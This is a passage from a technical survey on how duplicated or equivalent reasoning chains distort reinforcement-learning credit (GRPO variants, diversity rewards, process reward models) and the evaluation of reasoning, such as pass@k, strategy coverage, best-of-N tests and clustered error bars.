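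The forward probabilities are the chances of choosing each step. The backward probabilities divide an object's reward among the ways to build it. If an object has a reward of 6 and can be built in three orders, the rewards assigned to the three orders add up to 6.

This works only if the program detects when two sequences produce the same object. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (Ma, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a new node can be attached to any of three interchangeable nodes in a graph. All three actions produce the same graph, but ordinary training treats them as different, which makes the flow into that graph three times too large.

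Kim, Lee and Oh (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, worked out which objects this error favors. When a program builds graphs one node at a time, the effects of equivalent forward and backward steps mostly cancel, and the network samples each graph in proportion to R(x)/s(x), where R(x) is the graph's reward and s(x) is its number of symmetries. A molecule with four symmetries therefore appears a quarter as often as an equally good one with only the trivial symmetry. Multiplying the reward by s(x) once the graph is complete corrects this bias. When the program adds larger fragments, the bias instead favors symmetric fragments. The error matters in practice because 18 per cent of the molecules in one standard dataset have four or more symmetries.

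Reasoning chains raise the same problem. If the program treats every text as a separate object, sampling in proportion to reward gives an argument with a hundred acceptable wordings a hundred times the probability of an argument with one. Giving arguments equal weight would require dividing each chain's reward by the number of ways to word its argument. A program can calculate how many symmetries a graph has, but no similar formula gives the number of wordings, so the methods below use the number of copies in the sample instead.

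### Giving more credit to rare strategies

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, use the same quadratic equation to explain their method, Uniqueness-Aware Reinforcement Learning. During training, the model samples eight chains for each problem. A larger model from the same family then reads all eight in full and groups them by high-level strategy, ignoring differences in wording and in individual steps. If f is the number of chains in a chain's group, its new advantage is

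(1/f^α) × (r − μ)/σ,

where α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary GRPO.

The groups include wrong chains as well as correct ones. In the running example, the judge should group the three sign-error chains with the four correct uses of the formula, since all seven use the same strategy. With α = 1, each of the seven keeps a seventh of its advantage. The correct formula chains then receive 0.44 in total, less than the 0.775 for factoring. The penalty for each sign error shrinks from −1.29 to −0.18, but a wrong chain whose strategy no other chain shared would keep the full −1.29. Chains with rare strategies therefore keep more of their advantage, whether it is positive or negative.

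Hu and colleagues report AUC@K, the average height of the pass@k curve from k = 1 to K. The table shows AUC@256 for Qwen2.5-7B as a percentage. In the table, HLE refers to the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | Uniqueness-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30.2 | 27.3 | 33.5 |
| HLE | 29.1 | 27.3 | 29.1 |
| Physics | 32.2 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
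| Medicine | 68.2 | 68.6 | 69.0 |

GRPO made the model worse on the first three benchmarks when many samples were allowed. The new weights more than made up for this loss on AIME and physics, and just did so on HLE. With Qwen3-8B, the method also did slightly better than two others that encourage variety in different ways. On HLE, for example, its AUC@128 was 26.4 per cent, compared with 26.1 per cent for the better of the two.

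To test whether the model had learned more strategies, Hu and colleagues collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems and counted how many of their methods appeared among the model's correct chains in 32 samples. The trained model covered more methods than the model before any reinforcement learning on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On a geometry problem with five known methods, coverage rose from two to all five. But they did not compare it with a model trained by GRPO, so this test does not isolate the effect of the weights.

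### Cue-GRPO and its controls

Cue-GRPO, the method in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, replaces the judge with the list of 27 cues. A program splits each correct chain into steps, labels each step with the first matching cue and discards any cue found in more than three-quarters of the correct chains. It then groups chains by linking those whose counts of the remaining cues have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. The groups are rough; for example, one cue covers both "quadratic formula" and "factor", so the program could separate those two arguments only by other cues, such as a square root.

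Only correct chains enter the groups, and wrong chains keep their ordinary advantages. If N chains are correct and chain i is in a group of size |Cᵢ|, the program multiplies its advantage by

N × |Cᵢ|^(−α) / Σⱼ |Cⱼ|^(−α),

where the sum runs over the correct chains. The average multiplier is 1, so the total positive credit does not change. With α = 0 the rule is GRPO, and with α = 1 every group gets the same total. The main experiments use α = 0.8. If the program separated the formula from factoring in the running example, the multipliers would be 0.71 and 2.16, and the groups would receive 2.20 and 1.67 instead of 3.10 and 0.775.

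In a final adjustment, the program raises all the multipliers for correct chains by the same amount until the lowest is at least 1.05. In the example, the multipliers become 1.05 and 2.49, and the groups receive credit of 3.25 and 1.93. The full method therefore gives extra credit to the rare argument without reducing credit for the common one, and total positive credit rises by 34 per cent.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 MATH problems, with 64 chains per problem. They also included a reimplementation of Hu and colleagues' method and a version that combined a judge's groups with Cue-GRPO's weights. The table gives results on 90 AIME problems.

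| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | AUC@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 7.6% | 47.8% | 39.89 |
| Judge-based method, reimplemented | 8.4% | 44.4% | 38.25 |
| Judge's groups with Cue-GRPO's weights | 8.8% | 47.8% | 39.84 |
| Cue-GRPO | 8.6% | 52.2% | 42.75 |

At pass@256, Cue-GRPO solved four more problems than GRPO. It solved eight that GRPO missed and missed four that GRPO solved. Only 12 of its 2,048 chains on those eight problems were correct, so another round of sampling could easily give a different count. The comparison of correct chains on all 90 problems is more reliable. Cue-GRPO produced more correct chains on 29 problems and fewer on 15, with an average gain of 2.5 per problem.

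The headline result came from the most favorable of three runs. With different random seeds, the gains in AUC@256 were 0.63, 1.90 and 2.86, averaging 1.80. All three are positive, but the effect is about the size of the variation between runs, since GRPO's scores varied by 2.31 between seeds. In the two less favorable runs, Cue-GRPO's pass@1 was slightly below GRPO's. With another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUC@256 on AIME rose from 23.92 to 25.71.

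Separate training runs tested which parts of the method matter.

| Training | AUC@128 on AIME |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.64 |
| All correct advantages multiplied by 1.05 | 33.13 |
| Random groups | 34.09 |
| Cue groups, total positive credit unchanged | 35.05 |
| Cue groups, full method | 36.19 |

Random groups produced about 40 per cent of the full gain. A random label is unrelated to the argument in a chain, so correct chains with rare and common arguments get the same multiplier on average. The improvement must come from the larger total credit, the added randomness or chance differences between runs. Multiplying by 1.05 does not rule out the larger total credit as the explanation, because 1.05 is the smallest multiplier that the full method allows, and the method's average multiplier is higher.

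The version with unchanged total credit is better evidence that the distribution of credit matters, since it kept 68 per cent of the gain. But the results could still be due to chance. With the same settings and seed, GRPO scored 34.99 on AUC@128 in the main experiment and 32.64 in this one, a gap of 2.35, which is larger than the 2.10 between random groups and cue groups. The results are consistent with a benefit from grouping similar solutions, but confirming it would take several runs of each version.

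The weak result for the judge-based method does not refute Hu and colleagues either, because the reimplementation used a compressed judge. This judge read only the first 200 and last 500 characters of each chain, which may leave out most of the argument, and had to sort 64 chains at once instead of eight. The judge-based method did better on HLE, where its AUC@128 was 24.41, compared with 22.27 for GRPO and 23.06 for Cue-GRPO, so the best way to group chains may depend on the problems.

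### Putting variety into the reward

Uniqueness-Aware RL and Cue-GRPO change the advantages after subtracting the group mean, so when every chain is correct, all the advantages are zero and neither method gives a rare argument extra credit. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called DARLING, which instead changes the rewards before subtracting the mean. A classifier trained on human labels identifies which responses in a group mean the same thing. The reward for each response is its quality score times the share of the other responses that differ from it. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug", those two keep two-thirds of their quality scores and the other two keep all of theirs.

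The level of equivalence matters more here because subtracting the mean afterwards can change the sign of an advantage. The table gives each argument's total credit in the running example, with α = 1 for Uniqueness-Aware RL. DARLING does not divide by the standard deviation, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Formula, 4 chains | Factoring, 1 chain | Sign error, 3 chains |
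|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.10 | 0.77 | −3.87 |
| Uniqueness-Aware, grouped by strategy | 0.44 | 0.77 | −0.55 |
| Cue-GRPO, full method | 3.25 | 1.93 | −3.87 |
| DARLING, sign error separate | 0.64 | 0.59 | −1.23 |
| DARLING, grouped by strategy | −0.21 | 0.80 | −0.59 |

In the last row, each correct formula chain differs from only one of the other seven chains, so its reward is 1/7. This is below the group's mean reward of 0.20, so training would make these correct chains less probable. Developers who use this kind of reward for mathematics should at least keep correct and incorrect chains in separate groups.

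Most of the detailed results for DARLING come from open-ended requests, where a learned reward model scored whole responses. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number of distinct responses among ten samples fell from 5.28 to 2.08 with GRPO but rose to 5.49 with DARLING. Quality was also higher with DARLING, which had a win rate of 55.2 per cent on a standard test, compared with 48.7 per cent for GRPO. On competition mathematics, Li and colleagues used a rule-based checker for correctness and found that DARLING had higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes similar methods, such as DRA-GRPO, which reduces the reward of responses in crowded regions of meaning, and GAPO, which penalises over-represented answers.

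Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, found a flaw in combining variety bonuses with GRPO. Normally, one chain's reward doesn't affect the others', so subtracting the group's mean reward reduces noise without changing the average update. A variety bonus breaks that condition because a chain that differs from the others also makes them differ from it, which raises their rewards and the group mean.

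Suppose each chain's bonus is its average distance from the other K − 1 chains. If one chain becomes more distinctive and its own bonus rises by d, the others' bonuses rise by d/(K − 1) each, which adds another d in total. The group gains 2d. GRPO in effect compares the chain with the average of the others, so it credits the chain with only d − d/(K − 1). The share of the bonus that survives is

(K − 2) / (2(K − 1)).

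This is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight, and it never reaches one half. In a group of two, both chains always get the same bonus, so subtracting the mean removes it. Two correct solutions therefore get zero advantage whether they are different or copies of each other.

For a simple bonus like this one, a developer can compensate by multiplying it by 3 in groups of four or by 7/3 in groups of eight. No multiplier works for groups of two, and none works exactly for a bonus multiplied by quality, as in DARLING. The loss from DARLING's kind of reward may still be small. In Gao and colleagues' calculations with exact probabilities, GRPO reached 83 per cent of the best achievable value with groups of two and 96 per cent with groups of eight, the size that Li and colleagues used. GRPO did much worse with a reward closer to that of a reasoning task, which multiplies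 correctness by the number of strategies in the group. It reached 67 per cent with groups of two and only 44 per cent with groups of eight, because it settled on a single correct strategy.

Their remedy, Team-GRPO, credits each chain with the difference it makes to the reward of the whole group:

Aₖ = R(G) − K/(K − 1) × R(G without k).

Here R(G) is the total reward of the group, and R(G without k) is the total when the remaining chains are scored as a separate group. If the group has only two chains, removing one leaves a single chain with no other to measure its distance from, so Gao and colleagues estimate R(G without k) from the rest of the batch.

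They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on open-ended requests with a reward that combined quality and variety.

| Training | Distinct responses among ten | Quality of first response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of two | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of eight | 4.55 | 8.70 |

Team-GRPO kept the variety but made the first response somewhat worse, as the reward was designed to do. These were not reasoning tasks, so the benefit for mathematical chains is still untested.

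### Repetition without groups of arguments

Some methods don't require deciding which arguments are the same. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, look only at identical openings. GRPO applies a chain's advantage to every token in it. If n chains begin with the same tokens, the update for those tokens adds up n advantages, which equals n times the advantage that their average reward would receive. GRPO thus scores a shared opening by the average reward of the chains that continue from it, much like a PRM trained on success rates, but multiplies the score by the number of those chains.

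In Sullivan and Koller's example, six chains have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. Those three average 0.33, and the whole group averages 0.42. The shared opening therefore has a normalized advantage of −0.22, which GRPO applies three times, making the opening of the best chain less probable. Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides the update for each token by the number of chains that share the text up to that point. The opening's advantage is still negative, but it is applied only once.

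In one test, a small language model chose left or right four times, and the best path started with the same choices as several bad ones. Across six versions of the task, the model took the best path in 0 to 40 per cent of its last attempts when trained with GRPO, and in 36 to 75 per cent when trained with λ-GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, replacing GRPO with λ-GRPO raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.4 to 55.8 per cent without a KL penalty, and from 53.9 to 57.4 per cent with one. A small Llama model gained 1.6 points without the penalty and lost 0.2 with it.

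These gains do not show that GRPO was counting evidence twice. Three chains give a better estimate of an opening's value than one, and expected reward gives common openings more weight for the same reason it does common arguments. λ-GRPO's correction also applies only to identical text, so it would count "By the quadratic formula" and "Using the quadratic formula" in full as separate openings.

*SALT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares chains by their gradients, the directions in which each chain would change the model. Since the advantages in a group add up to zero, any part of the gradient that all the chains share cancels out. If every chain had the same gradient, the update would be zero however many chains there were.

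Chang and colleagues measure how many different directions a sample's gradients contain using the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of the gradients' inner products. If copies of the same argument in the running example had identical gradients, and the three arguments had orthogonal gradients of equal length, the eigenvalues would be proportional to 4, 3 and 1. The ratio would be 64/26, or about 2.5 directions from eight chains. When they increased the group size from 2 to 256, the ratio levelled off instead of growing with the number of chains.

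SALT keeps the part of the advantages along the main directions. When the updates largely cancel, it adds back some of the positive advantages along the minor directions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on MATH problems, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.3 to 32.1 per cent and pass@8 from 59.3 to 62.9 per cent, averaged over five runs. Almost all the other comparisons also showed gains. The method needs no definition of equivalence, but for the same reason we can learn little from its results about copied arguments in particular. Two chains can have similar gradients because they share a format, and an unusual gradient may come from odd phrasing.

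A chain's probability is an even simpler signal. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) subtracts γ log π(c) from the advantage of each correct chain, where γ is a positive constant, so improbable correct chains gain the most. It adds a similar term for wrong chains, which penalizes improbable ones more. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics. But the probability depends on the exact wording, so an oddly worded solution using the quadratic formula can earn a larger bonus than a plain solution by factoring. In Li and colleagues' tests on open-ended requests, a method that favored improbable responses produced 3.53 distinct responses out of ten, more than GRPO's 2.08 but well below DARLING's 5.49.

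### Rare chains and learned scorers

The main experiments that reweight reasoning chains all use rule-based checkers for mathematics. When DARLING and Team-GRPO use learned reward models, the models score whole responses to open-ended requests. No test seems to have combined rarity weights with a PRM. A rule-based checker passes any chain with the right answer, even if the reasoning is unsound. An unsound chain may well be the only one of its kind in the group, and rarity weights then give it extra credit. A PRM could detect some of these chains, so the combination is an obvious one to try.

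A PRM also makes mistakes, and rarity weights can amplify them. Suppose a learned verifier accepts the five correct chains in the running example and one wrong chain with an unusual argument, and rejects two chains with the sign error. GRPO gives the wrong chain 17 per cent of the positive credit. Cue-GRPO's formula, with α = 0.8 and correct grouping, raises that share to 30 per cent before the final adjustment. As training makes such chains more common, their weight falls, but by then the model has learned to write them. Some ways of combining PRM scores also reward repeated steps within a chain, which would add to the problem.

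## How does repetition distort the evaluation of reasoning?

Researchers judged the methods for rewarding rare solutions mainly by pass@k, which measures whether a model can solve a problem. Evaluations can instead measure how many different ways the model can solve it, or whether a verifier can tell good reasoning from bad. Copies of the same reasoning affect these three measurements differently.

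### What pass@k leaves out

To estimate pass@k for one problem, evaluators sample n chains, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. The standard estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k chains that contain no correct chain. In the running example, n is 8 and c is 5, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/28, or 0.89. Treating 5/8 as the exact success rate would give 1 − (3/8)², or 0.86, and this shortcut is too low on average.

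The estimate depends only on n, c and k, so it is the same whether the correct chains all repeat one argument or use several different ones. The table compares three models that each solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 in five of eight chains.

| Correct chains | pass@2 | Distinct arguments | Expected number in two correct chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five use the formula | 0.89 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Four use the formula, one factors | 0.89 | 2 | 1.4 |
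| Two use the formula, two factor, one completes the square | 0.89 | 3 | 1.8 |

The last column uses a measure from Lee and colleagues called cov@N, the expected number of distinct approaches among N correct solutions. If M correct solutions fall into classes of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the estimate is

Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)], summed over the classes.

Each term is pass@k with "belongs to class i" in place of "is correct". In the second row, a sample of two correct chains always includes the formula and includes factoring with probability 1 − 6/10 = 0.4.

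Pass@k can count copies of a chain separately without double counting, because each is a separate attempt at the problem. Merging copies first would raise pass@1 in the running example from 5/8 to 2/3, but a single sampled chain would still be correct only 5/8 of the time. It is a mistake, however, to read a high pass@k as evidence of variety. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, its pass@1 on a set of olympiad problems rose from 15.2 to 27.8 per cent and its pass@32 from 60.3 to 64.4 per cent, but its cov@16 on a separate set of problems that allow several approaches fell from 2.30 to 1.79.

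A fair count of distinct arguments requires the same number of correct chains from each model, because a model that is right more often has more chances to show a new argument. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) therefore sampled each model until it had 32 correct chains for a problem, up to a limit of 256 chains. On the 27 problems where every model had 32 correct chains, the average number of strategies was 1.86 before training, 1.74 after GRPO and 2.42 after the paper's own method, EAPO. This comparison leaves out any problem that at least one model solved in fewer than one chain in eight, and variety may matter most on those problems.

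### Comparing models with human solutions

Hu and colleagues compared their model's chains with human solutions to AIME problems. They typically collected three to five written solutions per problem and merged those with the same plan into a list of methods. Their measure, cover@n, is the share of listed methods that appear among the correct chains in n samples, so ten chains that use one method count once. On a combinatorics problem with four listed methods, the model covered one before training and three afterwards. Cover@n does not count valid methods that are missing from the list.

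Yang and colleagues used a list of 217 strategies for 80 competition problems, taken from the online community Art of Problem Solving. They asked four models from late 2025 and early 2026 for one solution to each problem and, separately, for multiple distinct solutions in one response. They kept separate counts of listed and unlisted strategies.

| Model | Accuracy, one solution | Distinct valid strategies | Share of human list found |
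|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 184 | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 152 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 151 | 59.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 110 | 46.1% |

These models have nearly the same accuracy but differ clearly in how many strategies they find. Together they also found 50 valid strategies that were not on the list. The gap between models and people is partly due to the design, since the list pools solutions from many people and each model gave one response per problem. But repeating the request did not close the gap. On 20 of the problems, even the best model had found only 39 of 55 listed strategies after three runs.

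*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts distinct responses to open-ended requests without using a reference list. It has 1,100 prompts, such as a request for a riddle or for a capital city in Africa. Two responses count as equivalent if someone who had seen one would gain little from seeing the other. A classifier trained on 1,000 labelled pairs sorts ten responses into classes, and the score is the number of classes. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. Small models often scored higher than large ones. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, averaged 6.74, while Llama-3.1-405B averaged 3.20. These models are now old and the prompts do not ask for derivations, so the results are of little use for judging mathematical reasoning in current models.

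A second score in *NoveltyBench* accounts for quality and gives no credit for repeats. *NoveltyBench* assumes that after each response a user asks for another with probability 0.8, so the first three responses have weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. If each is worth 10 points but the second repeats the first, the score for the three is 10 × 1.64/2.44, or 6.7. On this measure Llama-3.2-1B gets 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27, because many of its varied responses are poor.

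The classifier agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 test pairs, and errors of that size matter when the counts are small. If it wrongly split 21 per cent of equivalent pairs, independently each time, ten copies of a single answer would form about 2.1 classes on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below that, so the classifier is probably more reliable on obvious copies, but a difference of a few tenths between models could still be due to classifier errors.

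### How copies weaken best-of-N tests

Researchers often judge a PRM by its best-of-N accuracy. Suppose that 40 of 64 candidates repeat the same right argument, and the other 24 repeat three wrong ones. A PRM that scores copies alike only has to rank the right argument above three others, so the test is less demanding than its 40 × 24 = 960 pairs of right and wrong candidates suggest. Even a PRM that picked at random would succeed 62.5 per cent of the time, because the solver repeats the right argument so often.

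Lee and colleagues kept the number of candidates at 16 and varied the number of approaches. They used problems with at least three workable approaches, gave the solver a plan for each approach, and had the same PRM choose among the candidates every time.

| Solver | Best-of-16, one approach | Best-of-16, four approaches | pass@16, one approach | pass@16, four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.0% | 72.7% | 81.7% | 86.2% |
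| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.5% | 54.9% | 69.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.6% | 78.8% | 83.9% | 89.2% |

The PRM's result rose by 6 to 8 points although the PRM did not change. Most of the rise came from the candidates, since pass@16, the highest accuracy any selector could reach, rose almost as much. For Qwen2.5-3B, the PRM achieved 82 per cent of that maximum with one approach and 84 per cent with four. Best-of-N scores from papers that used different solvers are therefore hard to compare. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, best-of-16 accuracy rose only from 74.6 to 75.8 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

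Even with varied candidates, the test leaves little room to distinguish between PRMs. In the PRM study by Zhang and colleagues, majority voting over eight candidates averaged 66.2 per cent accuracy across seven benchmarks, and pass@8 averaged 74.7 per cent. Their 7-billion-parameter PRM reached 67.6 per cent, while every other PRM of about that size scored below majority voting.

The test also checks only the final answer. If an unsound argument reaches the right answer, each copy of it is another candidate that the PRM can choose without losing a point. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on completion labels, a judge's labels and human labels scored 65.9, 65.3 and 64.9 per cent respectively in best-of-8. The order was reversed on ProcessBench, which checks the steps. No PRM from another group found the error more than 28 per cent of the time in solutions with a right answer but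 a wrong step.

An evaluator can show the effect of copies by reporting random-choice, majority-vote and pass@N results for the same candidates. Repeating the test with one randomly chosen candidate from each class of equivalent chains would show how well the PRM ranks distinct arguments, provided no class mixes right and wrong chains. The original test is still useful to a developer who will face the same copies in practice.

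### Near-duplicate questions and error bars

Copies can also appear among the test questions. The usual standard error of an average score assumes independent questions, and near-duplicates violate that assumption because a model tends to get all versions right or all wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, a correction from the social sciences:

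SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)).

SE is the usual standard error, n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster.

Suppose a test has 100 problems in four wordings each, and a model solves 80 of the problems in every wording and the other 20 in none. The usual standard error is √(0.16/400), or 2 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 76 to 84 per cent. Clustering by problem gives a standard error of 4 points and an interval of about 72 to 88 per cent, which is correct because the extra wordings added no information about the model's ability.

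Miller's real examples include MGSM, which has 250 school math problems, each in ten languages. For an Anthropic model, the clustered standard error was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 for the usual standard error. The ratio implies that the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times as large as the usual one.

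Repeated samples for one question also form a cluster. If a model writes 64 chains for each of 30 AIME problems, the 1,920 chains cover only 30 independent questions. Miller advises averaging the scores for each question first. Extra samples reduce the noise from sampling but not the uncertainty from having few questions. In his example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, extra samples can cut the variance of the average by at most two-thirds.

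Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that researchers should choose clusters based on how they sampled the data or designed the experiment. If a benchmark's creators chose 100 problems and reworded each one, each problem and its rewordings form a natural cluster. *Position* (2025) warns that formulas like Miller's are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, and uses a Bayesian model with clusters instead.

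Clustering corrects the error bar but not the average. Suppose a model solves 63 of 90 distinct problems and all ten versions of one easy problem. Its average over the 100 items is 73 per cent, but it has solved 64 of 91 distinct problems, or 70 per cent. An evaluator who wants each problem to count once must also average within clusters before averaging across them.

### When a different derivation loses marks

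A grader that compares chains with a reference solution can also make the opposite mistake and penalise a valid chain for differing from the reference.

Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, use such a comparison as a training reward for questions about charts. The score for two texts a and b depends on the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

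s(a, b) = ½ (1 + cosine similarity).

The program compares each of the first few steps, which gather data from the chart, with the reference step in the same position. It then compares the rest of the derivation with the rest of the reference as a whole. The average score of the early steps and the score of the remainder add up to at most 2. If the question asks for the average of two bars and the reference reads the left bar first, a derivation that reads the right bar first may lose marks on both steps.

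In GRPO, this can penalise a correct chain. Suppose a right answer gets 1 point and conformity has a weight of 1. A near-copy of the reference with a cosine similarity of 0.9 in both parts gets 1.9 for conformity, and a different valid derivation with a similarity of 0.5 gets 1.5. If a group has seven correct near-copies and one correct alternative, with all other rewards equal, each near-copy totals 2.9 and the alternative totals 2.5. The alternative is below the group average of 2.85, so training makes it less probable. A near-copy with one wrong number might also get 1.9 for conformity, since encoders often give contradictory statements similar vectors.

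Sinha and colleagues use conformity to make derivations easier to audit, and enforce correctness with separate rewards for the answer, the chart type and the data table. Their choice is more reasonable for charts than for proofs, because most chart questions have few sensible solutions. *ExpRL* (2026) uses a looser comparison, in which a language model extracts two to six checkpoints from the reference and rates each step from 1 to 5 by how well it advances the reference path. Rewording a step should therefore not lower its rating. But if the reference for x² − 5x + 6 = 0 uses factoring, working out b² − 4ac advances none of its checkpoints.

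Studies of grading show that the risk is real but seldom measure how common it is. For example, *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that a language model sometimes gave students lower marks when their approach differed greatly from the instructor's. Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 87 per cent of marks for solution quality, while the model agreed with the graduate assistants on 67 per cent. Different approaches explain only some of that gap, because the model also graded errors more harshly and required more explicit steps.

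A stronger test is to give the grader a wrong reference, as *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) did with physics questions. Some correct answers got almost no marks because they differed from the false solution. The rank correlation between Claude Opus 4.5's marks and human marks was 0.885 with a correct solution and 0.719 with the false one. The graders evidently relied on the reference instead of only checking the physics. The experiment probably overstates the usual harm, because a correct answer contradicts a false solution but not a correct one that reasons differently.

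Removing the reference is not a good general remedy. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that references and marking schemes improved grading, and that without them the grader scored proofs too high and had trouble judging partial progress. Even with both, the grader gave some valid proofs very low marks because they came after an abandoned attempt in the same text.

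Several projects keep the reference but try to loosen its hold:

- *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) compares a chain with several valid solutions and rewards closeness to any of them. One problem about rotating masses has a reference that adds up each mass's angular momentum and another that uses the inertia tensor.
- The judge's instructions in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) are to match the steps of a different valid method to equivalent points in the marking scheme.
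- *QED-Nano* (2026) includes a grading prompt that treats the reference as an "anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity".
- *RefGrader* (2025) accepts alternative main steps but gives them no credit unless they are fully justified, so unfinished work on an unusual route may earn nothing.

Human graders can follow a simpler rule, as in *QEDBENCH* (2026), where they judged whether each proof was sound and gave full marks to complete proofs by any method.

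A benchmark has to include unusual valid proofs to detect a grader that penalises them. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made 48 test solutions by inserting errors into the reference solutions to six olympiad problems. None of the 20 models they tested agreed with expert marks as well as two experts agreed with each other. This design tests well whether a grader notices errors, but every test solution starts from the reference route, so a grader that penalised all other routes could still do well. The 48 solutions also form only six clusters, one per problem, so small differences between graders mean little.

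### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation that counts arguments should state its level of equivalence, because seven of the eight chains in the running example share a strategy but only four of those seven are correct. It should also name the program, model or people that grouped the chains, and give their rates of false merges and false splits on similar chains. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because two judges with the same accuracy can rank models differently. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 each agreed with human labels on 85 per cent of pairs. According to both judges, every model trained with reinforcement learning used fewer approaches than the original model. But the model trained with a method that rewards varied equations ranked first of the four trained models under GPT-5.2 and last under Claude.

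If a model was trained against a judge, the evaluator should use a different judge. In the same study, the number of approaches fell by 18 per cent during training when counted by the judge that supplied the reward, and by 38 per cent when counted by an independent judge.

Finally, the evaluator should report results with and without merging, along with the number of chains and classes. For the running example, the report could state that five of eight chains were correct, that merging rewordings left two correct arguments and one incorrect one, and that a weighted vote picked the right answer either way. With six copies of the sign error instead of three, the vote would pick the wrong answer before merging and the right one after. Reporting both results would show readers that the outcome depended on how the evaluator counted copies.
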